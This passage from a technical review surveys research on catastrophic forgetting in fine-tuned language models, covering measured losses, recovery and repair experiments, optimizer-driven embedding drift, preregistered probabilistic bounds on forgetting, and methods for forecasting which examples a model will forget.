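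The overall figures depend on how the survey groups the questions, because every group counts equally. The "Culture" group often had the largest losses, but it contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations. The models sampled their answers, so random variation adds a little to both the losses and the gains. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that seems to have hardly changed in training, still lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

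Some of the lost answers were still in the models. After training on code, some models wrote the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Code models made by further pretraining also seemed to forget much more when Harmon and colleagues asked questions in a chat format than when they showed the models a few worked examples first. These losses matter to a user who needs the right format, but they aren't losses of knowledge. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly restored general abilities without retraining the fine-tuned models.

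### Differences between released models

Comparing a model with its own earlier version controls for what it knew at the start, but doesn't show which part of the training caused the losses. For example, OpenMath2, which lost 28.8%, and INTELLECT-2 differ in size, model family, training data and method. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale reasoning training, though broader data seemed to help.

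The survey also found similar forgetting after SFT and RL, which appears to contradict the controlled experiments in which RL preserved old skills better. But it did not match models by how much they had learned. Of two models trained with RL, INTELLECT-2 forgot very little but had barely improved at the mathematics it was trained on, while Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4%, partly because it followed the prompt poorly. Neither result is strong evidence about RL in general.

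Developers are also unlikely to publish a model that has obviously lost its general abilities, so a survey of released models probably underestimates how much damage careless fine-tuning can do.

Multiple-choice questions also miss some losses. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues) found that open-source reasoning models had become worse at core skills such as perception. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 80 billion weights and found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as in knowledge. The pattern differed between model families, and no countermeasure worked for all of them.

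## Experiments on recovering a lost skill

When a fine-tuned model fails a test it used to pass, the skill may be gone from its weights, or the model may still have the skill but no longer use it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by changing the prompt, retraining the model briefly, reading its internal activations or editing its weights.

### What each experiment can prove

If a new prompt brings back a lost answer without containing it, the answer must still be in the weights, because only the prompt has changed. If the prompt fails, the answer may still be there, since another prompt might work. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan used this test in 2024. They proposed that a language model infers from the prompt which task to do, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. The fine-tuning data were mostly English, so they tried to counter the bias by translating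 prompts into other languages, which made them look less like those data. The models regained some of their lost abilities.

Retraining on a few old examples can quickly restore a lost skill, but the model may be learning it afresh. Recovery is convincing evidence that the skill survived fine-tuning only if those examples could not have taught the model the answers it then gives.

Researchers often look for a skill in a network's internal activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network can use it. The probe may also learn the task itself, so researchers need to compare it with a probe trained on a network that never had the skill.

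Edits usually rely on a copy of the original weights. Restoring all of them brings back every old skill, whether or not the fine-tuned model still held it. A successful edit that restores less of the original is therefore better evidence that the fine-tuned model still held the skill.

Indirect signs are weaker evidence than any of these tests. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting as lost access, based on the probability the model still gave to one statement of each fact. It acknowledges that this doesn't show the facts can be recovered.

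### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a retraining test that can distinguish recovery from relearning. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about the same people. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

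The team then retrained the model on half of the old data for one pass and tested it on the other half. The retraining set was large, but one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so the model could succeed only if it still stored the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of the new task.

Zheng and colleagues' safety experiment is less conclusive. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient assistant lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. But refusing is one simple behaviour, and ten examples might also teach it to a model that never had safety training. They don't report testing such a model.

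They attribute the collapse on the biographies to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the old question training had, and seemed to undo it. Preventing this was hard, even though the facts survived:

| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
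| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay with 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

The projection removed the average direction of those first steps, measured over ten trial runs. The steps' direction varied too much between runs, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4.

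### Hidden first, erased later

Forgetting can partly reverse during fine-tuning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's facts were drawn from different lists of possible answers, such as different lists of cities. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose facts all came from B's lists. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered although group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

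The collapse comes from a shift that all the old facts share. Because every new answer is on B's lists, early training raises those answers' scores whatever the question. Suppose the right answer to a question about A scores 5, its best rival from A's list scores 2, and the answers on B's list score 1. If every B answer gains 6 points, B's answers win with 7, but the right answer still has the highest score on A's list. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from each old fact's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which comes from changes specific to each fact.

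The shift later shrinks because the network rescales its internal activity to a fixed length, so a large shared component leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared component interferes with them, and training reduces it.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, known facts recovered in the same way after fine-tuning on invented people with random answers, but not after fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers. The type of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift probably stays useful to the new task. Removing the strongest singular direction from each matrix's update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited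 version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when its accuracy on the new facts was the same.

In their grammar experiments, Luo and colleagues compared the network's activations on pairs of sequences that expressed the same symbol, one using a rule from the fine-tuning data and the other using a dropped rule. The activations stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped producing the dropped rules, which suggests that a skill can stay hidden in the network for a long time.

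The proposed explanation is that updates in a consistent direction suppress the behaviour, while accumulated noise in the updates erases the representation. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps agree in direction, but only about η√t if they are random. Moving a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Suppression and erasure times followed these respective scalings over a tenfold range of learning rates, so lowering the rate to a tenth delays suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold. A pull towards the original weights could prevent erasure altogether without slowing suppression.

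They found a similar pattern in a model that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. It stopped writing in French long before step 100. Until about step 100, adding French back to the training data restored the skill immediately, but after that the model relearned French much less easily.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, published in May, repair a model using only its weights before and after fine-tuning. Their method, DG-Hard, treats the update to each weight matrix as a few strong directions that carry the new task, plus random noise that does the damage:

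1. Subtract the old matrix from the new one and compute the singular values of the difference.
2. Set every singular value below a threshold to zero. For a square matrix, the threshold is 2.86 times the median singular value.
3. Add what remains to the old matrix.

Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were each fine-tuned on seven tasks, and every resulting model was tested on nine other benchmarks. Of these 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The table compares DG-Hard with interpolation, which moves every weight the same fraction of the way back to its value before fine-tuning, and with FAPM, which undoes most of the individual weight changes.

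| Method | Losses repaired | Gains on other benchmarks kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Interpolation | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions lowered its score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss, and interpolation recovered 92%. DG-Hard's main advantage is preserving more of the improvements on other benchmarks.

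A repaired model that keeps 97.3% of its new-task score can keep a much smaller share of what it gained from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the score from 80% to 90% and the repaired model scores 87.6%, it has kept only about three quarters of the gain.

The repair's success doesn't confirm the noise theory either. The experiments on random directions showed that large models tolerate random weight changes well, so pure noise is unlikely to cause such damage. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest direction of each update, the part DG-Hard is most certain to keep. Weakening the strongest intruder dimensions also reduced forgetting in LoRA models. Different kinds of fine-tuning may do their damage in different parts of the update. All these edits also bring the model closer to its original weights.

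HyperRepair, published in October, adds a small side network that corrects a fine-tuned model's final activations without changing its weights. The side network adds about 0.13% to the number of weights. A gate switches the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts about the new task. Tang and colleagues first trained such side networks for models fine-tuned on nine subjects. They then trained a generator to produce a side network for another fine-tuned model, based on how that model's activations differ from the original model's on 150 prompts.

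They tested the repair on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each fine-tuned with LoRA on one of three further subjects. Fine-tuning had left the models with about 82% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. The repair raised this to 93.4%, closing roughly 60% of the gap, and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the new task. Some skills remained badly damaged. After fine-tuning on spoken commands, Llama's score on one programming test had fallen from 47.6% to 1.2%, and the repair raised it only to 16.8%.

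This recovery is also weak evidence that the skills had survived, because the first side networks were trained on general questions with correct answers and may have learned the skills from them. In one case the model clearly learned something new during the repair. After being fine-tuned on reading comprehension and then repaired, Qwen averaged 66.7% on the general benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for the original model.

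### Tokens that are absent from the new data

Another result from October 2026 seems to contradict the success of these repairs. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found much of the forgetting in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely or never appear in the new data. A token's output embedding is a list of weights, w, and the model scores the token by taking the inner product of w and the model's internal state, h.

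If a token never appears as the correct answer, the gradient for its output weights is always ph, where p is the probability the model gives the token and h is the model's final hidden state. Each step therefore lowers the token's score a little. With plain gradient descent the steps would be tiny, because p is tiny. But Adam divides the gradient by its recent size plus a small constant ε, normally 0.00000001. For a steady gradient of 0.0000001, the step is then 91% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 reduces the step to 0.1% of the learning rate.

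Han and colleagues raised ε in this way for the output embeddings only and trained models with up to 12 billion weights on Korean text. In seven of eight models, this removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting, generally without reducing what they learned. The eighth was unstable at its best learning rate. The same change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting when the new data were ordinary English instructions, where few tokens are missing.

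Researchers also tried to undo the drift after training. In three models, they removed different amounts of the shared direction in which the embeddings of tokens absent from the fine-tuning data had moved. At best, this reversed 0.7% of the forgetting in one model, 2.5% in another and 4.6% in the third. Removing the direction completely made the models lose between 8% and 134% of what they had learned from fine-tuning.

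The proposed explanation is that other weight changes compensate for the drift. Undoing the rest of the movement in these embeddings while keeping the shared drift made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. A toy model shows how undoing only the drift can increase the error. Suppose the outputs on two old inputs are a + b and a + c, and both should be 1. At first a is 1, and b and c are 0. Training lowers a to −1 and raises b to 2.5 and c to 1.5, so the outputs become 1.5 and 0.5, with a total squared error of 0.5. Restoring a alone gives 3.5 and 2.5, with an error of 8.5, and restoring it only partway also increases the error. Moving all three weights halfway back gives 1.25 and 0.75, with an error of 0.125. If a had never drifted, b and c would not have needed to compensate.

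Both findings can be true because the figure of under 5% applies to edits of the drifted embeddings alone, whereas DG-Hard edits whole weight matrices throughout the network and HyperRepair adds a trained correction. Han and colleagues also tried interpolation, in a Qwen model trained on Korean with a little replay. Moving all the weights 5% of the way back reversed 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the learning. Moving them halfway back reversed 81% of the forgetting but lost 30% of the learning. Repair after training therefore worked in that model, but it meant losing some of the new learning, which the change during training mostly avoided. The team did not test whether prompting or retraining could recover the old skills, so the failure of the narrow edits doesn't show that those skills were gone.

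### What this means for bounds

A large rise in loss doesn't prove that a model has lost information. If fine-tuning makes a model swap "yes" and "no", the probability of the right answer can fall from 0.99 to 0.01 and the loss can rise from 0.01 to 4.6, but anyone who knows about the swap can still recover every answer. So a lower bound on forgetting, measured by loss, is not a lower bound on how much information was erased, and proving that the information survives puts no useful limit on how high the loss can go.

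An upper bound on the loss is more informative, but only about the questions it covers. If the right answers keep more than half of the probability, the model must still have whatever it needs to give them, but it may lose information that those questions don't test. The bilingual model wrote almost no French before or after its representation of French deteriorated, so the amount of French it wrote could not reveal the deterioration.

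The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who relies on an old skill needs a limit on how much of it is lost. A large loss doesn't prove that a dangerous skill is gone, so anyone trying to remove one has to test whether prompts, retraining or edits bring it back.

### Why fine-tuning is easy to undo

A model can also easily lose what it learned in fine-tuning. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes experiments in which Pythia-70M, a small language model, was fine-tuned and then trained on pretraining data again. Here the fine-tuned behaviour is the earlier skill that may erode, and the change in its loss at each training step again splits into a slope term and a curvature term.

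The curvature term mattered more when fine-tuning data made up a larger share of the fine-tuning mixture. The loss on those data then curved more sharply in the direction the weights moved during later training. Further training can therefore erase fine-tuned behaviour even when its gradient doesn't conflict with the gradient on the fine-tuning data. This may be why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes its effects last longer, though the evidence comes from a model with only 70 million weights.

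*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that deliberately erased knowledge can also return during training on unrelated material. Random drift alone did not explain this well, because the weights consistently moved along the same line as during the erasure.

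## Tests of bounds computed before training

Before fine-tuning a model, Su and Zhang calculate, for each of 64 facts, an upper limit on the probability that the run will make the model forget that fact. They then repeat the run many times to test whether the limits hold.

### The setting

Su and Zhang first train a model on 320 invented facts, each linking a made-up name to one of four answers. They protect 64 of these facts and test them with a question format not used in training. They then train the model on 128 new facts of the same kind. In other experiments, the protected facts are true ones that the model learned in pretraining, and the new data are 256 false statements from CounterFact about other subjects.

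Su and Zhang tested the bounds on five Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All training used LoRA with rank 8. The second stage used SGD for 40 steps, or 80 in one study, with gradients clipped to a norm of at most 1. They checked the margins every ten steps.

The runs start from the same weights and differ only in the order of the training examples. One of them, the reference run, shows how each fact's margin changes during training. The bounds cover only facts that stay correct throughout the reference run, about 65% of the protected facts. "Before training" therefore means before the other runs but after the full reference run.

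### Measuring how margins respond

Su and Zhang use probes to measure how a small disturbance at one step affects a fact later:

1. Find the eight main directions in the margin gradients of 16 protected facts.
2. Return to one step of the reference run, move the weights by 0.02 along one of these directions, and replay the rest of the run with the same examples in the same order.
3. Do the same with the opposite move, and divide the difference between the two resulting margins by 0.04.

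If the margin ends at 0.71 after one move and 0.69 after the other, the response coefficient is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction should then change the margin by 0.05.

This response model was accurate for small disturbances. At a learning rate of 0.002, its predictions had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes in six models. For random directions, the correlation was only 0.057, because their effects were smaller than the numerical noise in the computation.

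Even so, five predictions of forgetting based on the response model failed. Su and Zhang had preregistered all five, fixing each prediction and its success criterion before the test. For example, they predicted that changing the direction of noise added during training would change the forgetting rate by 14.5 percentage points, but the measured difference was 3.2 points. A statistic meant to rank facts by prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.639 with that error at first, but only 0.075 on 128 new facts.

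The high correlations come from weight changes far too small to cause forgetting. In Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang validated the response model up to a distance of 0.08, where its relative error was already 37%. The median margin was 0.71 and the median response was 0.50, so the weights must move about 0.71/0.50 = 1.4 for the model to forget a typical fact. The random part of 40 SGD steps alone moves them about 0.77. Every run therefore leaves the region where the response model was accurate, whether or not the model forgets anything.

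### What local measurements cannot determine

Su and Zhang's coupling theorem separates two sources of error. Let P(A) be the true probability of an event A during training and Q(A) the probability that a local model predicts. While the weights stay in the measured region, let ε_t be the largest error in the probabilities that the local model assigns to the outcomes of step t. Then

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ P(the run leaves the region) + Σ ε_t.

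With 40 steps, an error of 0.001 per step and no chance of leaving the region, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.04. If every run leaves the region, the first term is 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

Their non-identifiability theorem shows that more precise measurements inside the region cannot solve this problem. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and researchers know exactly how training behaves between −1 and 1. The first step takes the weight to 2 with probability 0.3. From there, the next step might push the weight back, so the model keeps a fact, or further away, so the model loses it. Training behaves identically between −1 and 1 in both cases, but the probability of forgetting is 0 in one and 0.3 in the other. Any single prediction is therefore wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

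The theorem allows any smooth behaviour outside the measured region, though real networks may be more regular. A limit on how quickly the responses can change would rule out many of these behaviours, but it would have to hold at unmeasured weights, as with the remainder of a Taylor expansion.

### The Freedman bound

Su and Zhang therefore prove a bound for a linear stand-in for the model. In the stand-in, each margin equals its value in the reference run plus the effects of the random part of every gradient step, calculated from the response coefficients. Each random part averages zero given the steps before it, so the running total is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its current value.

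Freedman's inequality limits the probability that a martingale ever moves far from its starting point. Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, explains that small deviations behave roughly as under a normal distribution, while the probability of large ones falls more slowly, at a rate that depends on the largest possible step. For the stand-in, the inequality gives

probability of forgetting ≤ exp(−a′² / (2(V + c a′/3))), where a′ = a − R.

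The inputs are:

- **a**, the smallest margin in the reference run, minus a buffer of 0.01;
- **V**, the variance of the total random effect, which Su and Zhang set to twice their estimate;
- **c**, the most that one step's random part can change the margin, which is finite because of the clipping;
- **R**, the most that changes in the response coefficients can add to the fall in the margin.

R is necessary because the effect of a disturbance changes as training continues. The proof uses the end-of-run coefficients at every check, and R covers the largest difference this can make. If R is at least a, the bound cannot certify the fact.

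Take a = 0.7, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05. If R is 0.2, a′ is 0.5 and the bound is exp(−0.25/0.0567) = 0.012. The table also shows the Azuma bound, exp(−a′²/(2Tc²)), for T = 40 steps:

| R | a′ | Freedman bound | Azuma bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.0004 | 0.086 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The Azuma bound assumes that every step has the largest possible effect, which makes the variance 40 × 0.05² = 0.1, five times V. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that Freedman's inequality is strictly sharper when the actual variance is well below this worst case. In this example, certifying the fact at the 5% level requires R to be below about 0.30.

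The proof covers only the stand-in, which also uses the reference run, a single random run, in place of the average run. If the reference run had a lucky order of examples, a is too large.

### Results over 112 conditions

A condition is one combination of model, dataset, learning rate and random seed. For nearly every condition, Su and Zhang made 32 test runs, each with its own order of examples. They counted a bound as failed in a condition if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the limit allowed. The table gives results for all 112 conditions. A fact-run is one certified fact in one test run. The percentages are shares of the facts that survived the reference run.

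| Rule | Facts certified | Conditions with a failure | Facts forgotten / fact-runs | Losses the limits allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman, ignoring R | 81.0% | 14 | 344 / 118,928 | 467.5 |
| Freedman, separate coefficients for each check | 74.5% | 5 | 188 / 109,264 | 513.4 |
| Complete Freedman | 23.8% | 0 | 0 / 34,256 | 130.8 |
| Azuma, ignoring R | 17.3% | 0 | 0 / 24,688 | 178.8 |

The Freedman bound that ignores R failed on 34 facts, all of which had R ≥ a. Its total losses were still below the allowed number, so an average over all facts would not have shown these failures.

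R seems to work mainly as a warning that the response model has broken down. The version with separate coefficients for each check does not need R in its proof, but it also failed, again only on facts with R at least a. On the 34 facts, the margins varied across test runs a median of 14.6 times as much as the response model predicted, compared with 1.6 times for facts with R below a. In 44,976 fact-runs, the models forgot no facts with R below a, including those that the complete bound did not certify.

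Even for facts with R below a, the variance estimate was usually too low. For 59.2% of these facts, the margins varied more than the doubled variance allows. The complete bound still held because the facts it certifies are far from being forgotten. For 99% of the certified facts, a − R was more than three times the standard deviation of the final margin across test runs.

The bound is conservative, so it excludes many facts that would have survived. The complete bound certified 23.8% of the facts that stayed correct in the reference run, or about 15% of all protected facts. It did worst on the true facts. In the new conditions with CounterFact, it certified only 3% of eligible facts in Qwen3-0.6B and 10% in Llama-3.2-1B.

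No single condition tests a bound strictly. With 32 runs and a correction for testing 64 facts, a fact with a 5% limit counts as a failure only if the model forgets it in at least eight runs. The zero losses across all runs are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of failures in individual conditions.

### Preregistered and post hoc evidence

Su and Zhang noticed that R mattered only after seeing some results, so the 41 earlier conditions are post hoc evidence. They had planned the main study, on new conditions, to test a different rule, which chose one bound for each whole condition. It used the Freedman bound without R if the median of a/√V among the certified facts was at least 30, and the Azuma bound otherwise. This rule worked in every earlier condition but failed in five of the 31 new ones, one more than the criterion allowed. A condition with a high median can still contain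 a few facts with a large R.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses about R after looking at 15 of the new conditions. They tested these hypotheses on 19 conditions whose test runs had not yet started, then on 24 more. The complete bound held in all 43 of these conditions, which is the main preregistered result in its favour.

The criterion was lenient, though. It allowed three failing conditions in each test, so the Freedman bound that ignores R would also have passed, since it failed in two conditions in the first test and one in the second. In the second test, 13 of the 24 conditions had no forgetting among eligible facts, so they could not have revealed a bad bound.

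The preregistered evidence on where failures occur is even weaker. The simplified bound failed on only three facts in the 43 conditions. All three had R at least a, but so did about 62% of all the facts that this bound certified across the 112 conditions, so all three would have R at least a by chance about a quarter of the time. The second test required at least five such facts for a verdict and had only one, so Su and Zhang left that question undecided.

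The results also varied greatly with the random seed. In Qwen3-0.6B at one learning rate, the number of losses ranged from 0 to 233. Rebuilding one condition with the same settings, software and type of processor gave different starting weights and a different outcome. Su and Zhang conclude that the bounds must be recomputed for each starting state.

### Cost and scope

Probing eight directions with two signs each takes 16 replays from each starting step. Replaying from steps 0, 10, 20 and 30 to the end of a 40-step run takes 1,600 steps in total, equal to 40 full runs. Su and Zhang report a median of 38 test runs for 40 steps and 68 for 80 steps.

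Repeating the actual training is a serious alternative. If a fact is retained in all 59 runs, its probability of being lost is below 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. This method requires no linear approximation, and the same runs test every fact. For an 80-step training run, it also takes less compute than the probes.

Simulation becomes impractical for much smaller probabilities, since certifying a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. A formula can give such limits with little computation, but they may be wrong. In the main study, the simplified bound gave some facts limits below 0.1%. Those limits averaged 0.01%, but the models forgot these facts in 0.32% of test runs.

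A simpler rule, which needs only the reference run, certifies every fact whose *a* is at least 0.66. Su and Zhang chose this threshold using the earlier conditions. In the 71 new conditions, the rule certified 12% of eligible facts without a failure, compared with 19% for the complete bound, so the probes added seven percentage points.

Someone who fine-tunes a model once can just test the result. Su and Zhang think the probabilities are useful when developers repeat an update from the same starting weights, for example to adapt a shared model for many users. But the limits apply only when the same data is reordered, so users with different data would need their own probes.

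The results do not cover full fine-tuning or Adam, which many developers use. Doubling a disturbance roughly doubled its effect throughout the run with SGD, but only for about the first ten steps with Adam. Still, Su and Zhang's method predicts future runs from earlier ones, whereas the overlap score and the comparison of a LoRA update with its threshold require the finished update.

### Restricting the weights in advance

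Developers can get a stronger guarantee by changing the training. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a safe interval for each weight before the new task begins. If a weight then leaves its interval, they move it back to the nearest endpoint, whatever the new data or training method.

The method checks a set of intervals by calculating the lowest and highest values that each layer's output could take, one layer after another. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy on a sample of old data. The method widens the intervals as far as possible while keeping that minimum above a chosen level. A correction accounts for the difference between the sample and the whole old task. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this correction lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about four percentage points.

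Suppose an old answer is correct as long as the sum of two weights is positive, and both weights start at 1. If each weight must stay between 0.1 and 1.9, the sum stays at least 0.2. But these intervals also forbid raising one weight by 1.5 and lowering the other by 1.5, which would leave the sum unchanged.

Such restrictions can prevent new learning. In one test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20%, but it rose to 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used examples of that task to decide which weights could change. The calculated ranges also become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In the language experiments, the researchers trained and certified only a linear classifier on top of frozen text embeddings, so the method has not yet given a guarantee for fine-tuning a whole language model.

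### Forecasting forgotten examples

Replay only requires knowing which old examples a model is most likely to forget, not the probability of forgetting each one. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected individual errors in language models with up to 3 billion weights and predicted which old answers would become wrong.

Correcting one answer can unexpectedly change an unrelated one. Correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. The correction lowered the score of the word "duplicates" slightly more than that of "not", even on the weight-loss questions, where "duplicates" had led by only 0.07 and ended up 0.07 behind.

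Jin and Ren's best method trains a second model to compare the corrected example with each old one, and also uses how often earlier corrections made the fine-tuned model forget that old example. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted forgetting that was correct with the share of forgotten examples that the method predicted. When they fine-tuned all the weights of BART0, the method scored 67.2 out of 100, compared with 55.8 for a rule based only on how often each example had been forgotten before. On FLAN-T5-Large, the gap was smaller, with the method scoring 51.5 and the rule 48.4.

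These forecasts were accurate enough to improve replay. After a series of corrections, BART0's score on old examples fell by 9.3% without replay, by 5.8% with random replay, and by 1.6% with replay of the examples that the method predicted the model would forget.

Forgetting also follows simple patterns across tasks. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and recorded the rise in loss on about 140,000 old documents. A formula that multiplies one number for the task by one for the document explained more than half of the variance in these rises. Under this formula, the same documents are always the most fragile. Adding two more such products raised the share explained to over 69%. The patterns were more complicated in newer, more capable models.

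One method forecasts how much a new task will cause a model to forget by measuring forgetting on 30 old examples after fine-tuning, or after the first 10% of it, and using results from earlier tasks to infer forgetting on the other examples. On an instruction-tuned OLMo model, this gave an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler forecast that added an average effect for the task to one for the example scored 55.8, so most of the success came from knowing which tasks cause more forgetting and which examples are more easily forgotten.

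In OLMo-1B, the inner product of each example's gradient with the actual weight change had almost no correlation with forgetting (−0.003). This inner product is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, so here too a first-order calculation failed to predict the result of a full run.

Researchers can also rank risks without any trial fine-tuning. Han and colleagues use only token counts to rank datasets by how much forgetting they are likely to cause in a given base model. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) scored 50,000 instruction examples before and after training OLMo-2-7B on chemistry text. The model forgot more of the examples that were unfamiliar to its base version, meaning those on which the base version had a high loss. But *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that neither a model's latent knowledge of biological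 terms nor the terms' popularity in the pretraining data significantly predicted which terms it would forget.

An accurate ranking of facts by risk does not show how likely a loss is. The ranking could be the same whether a run forgets its most fragile fact 90% of the time or 5% of the time. A valid bound may also rank facts poorly. In five of six earlier conditions where Su and Zhang compared the two, the margin in the reference run ranked facts by risk better than the simplified Freedman bound did.
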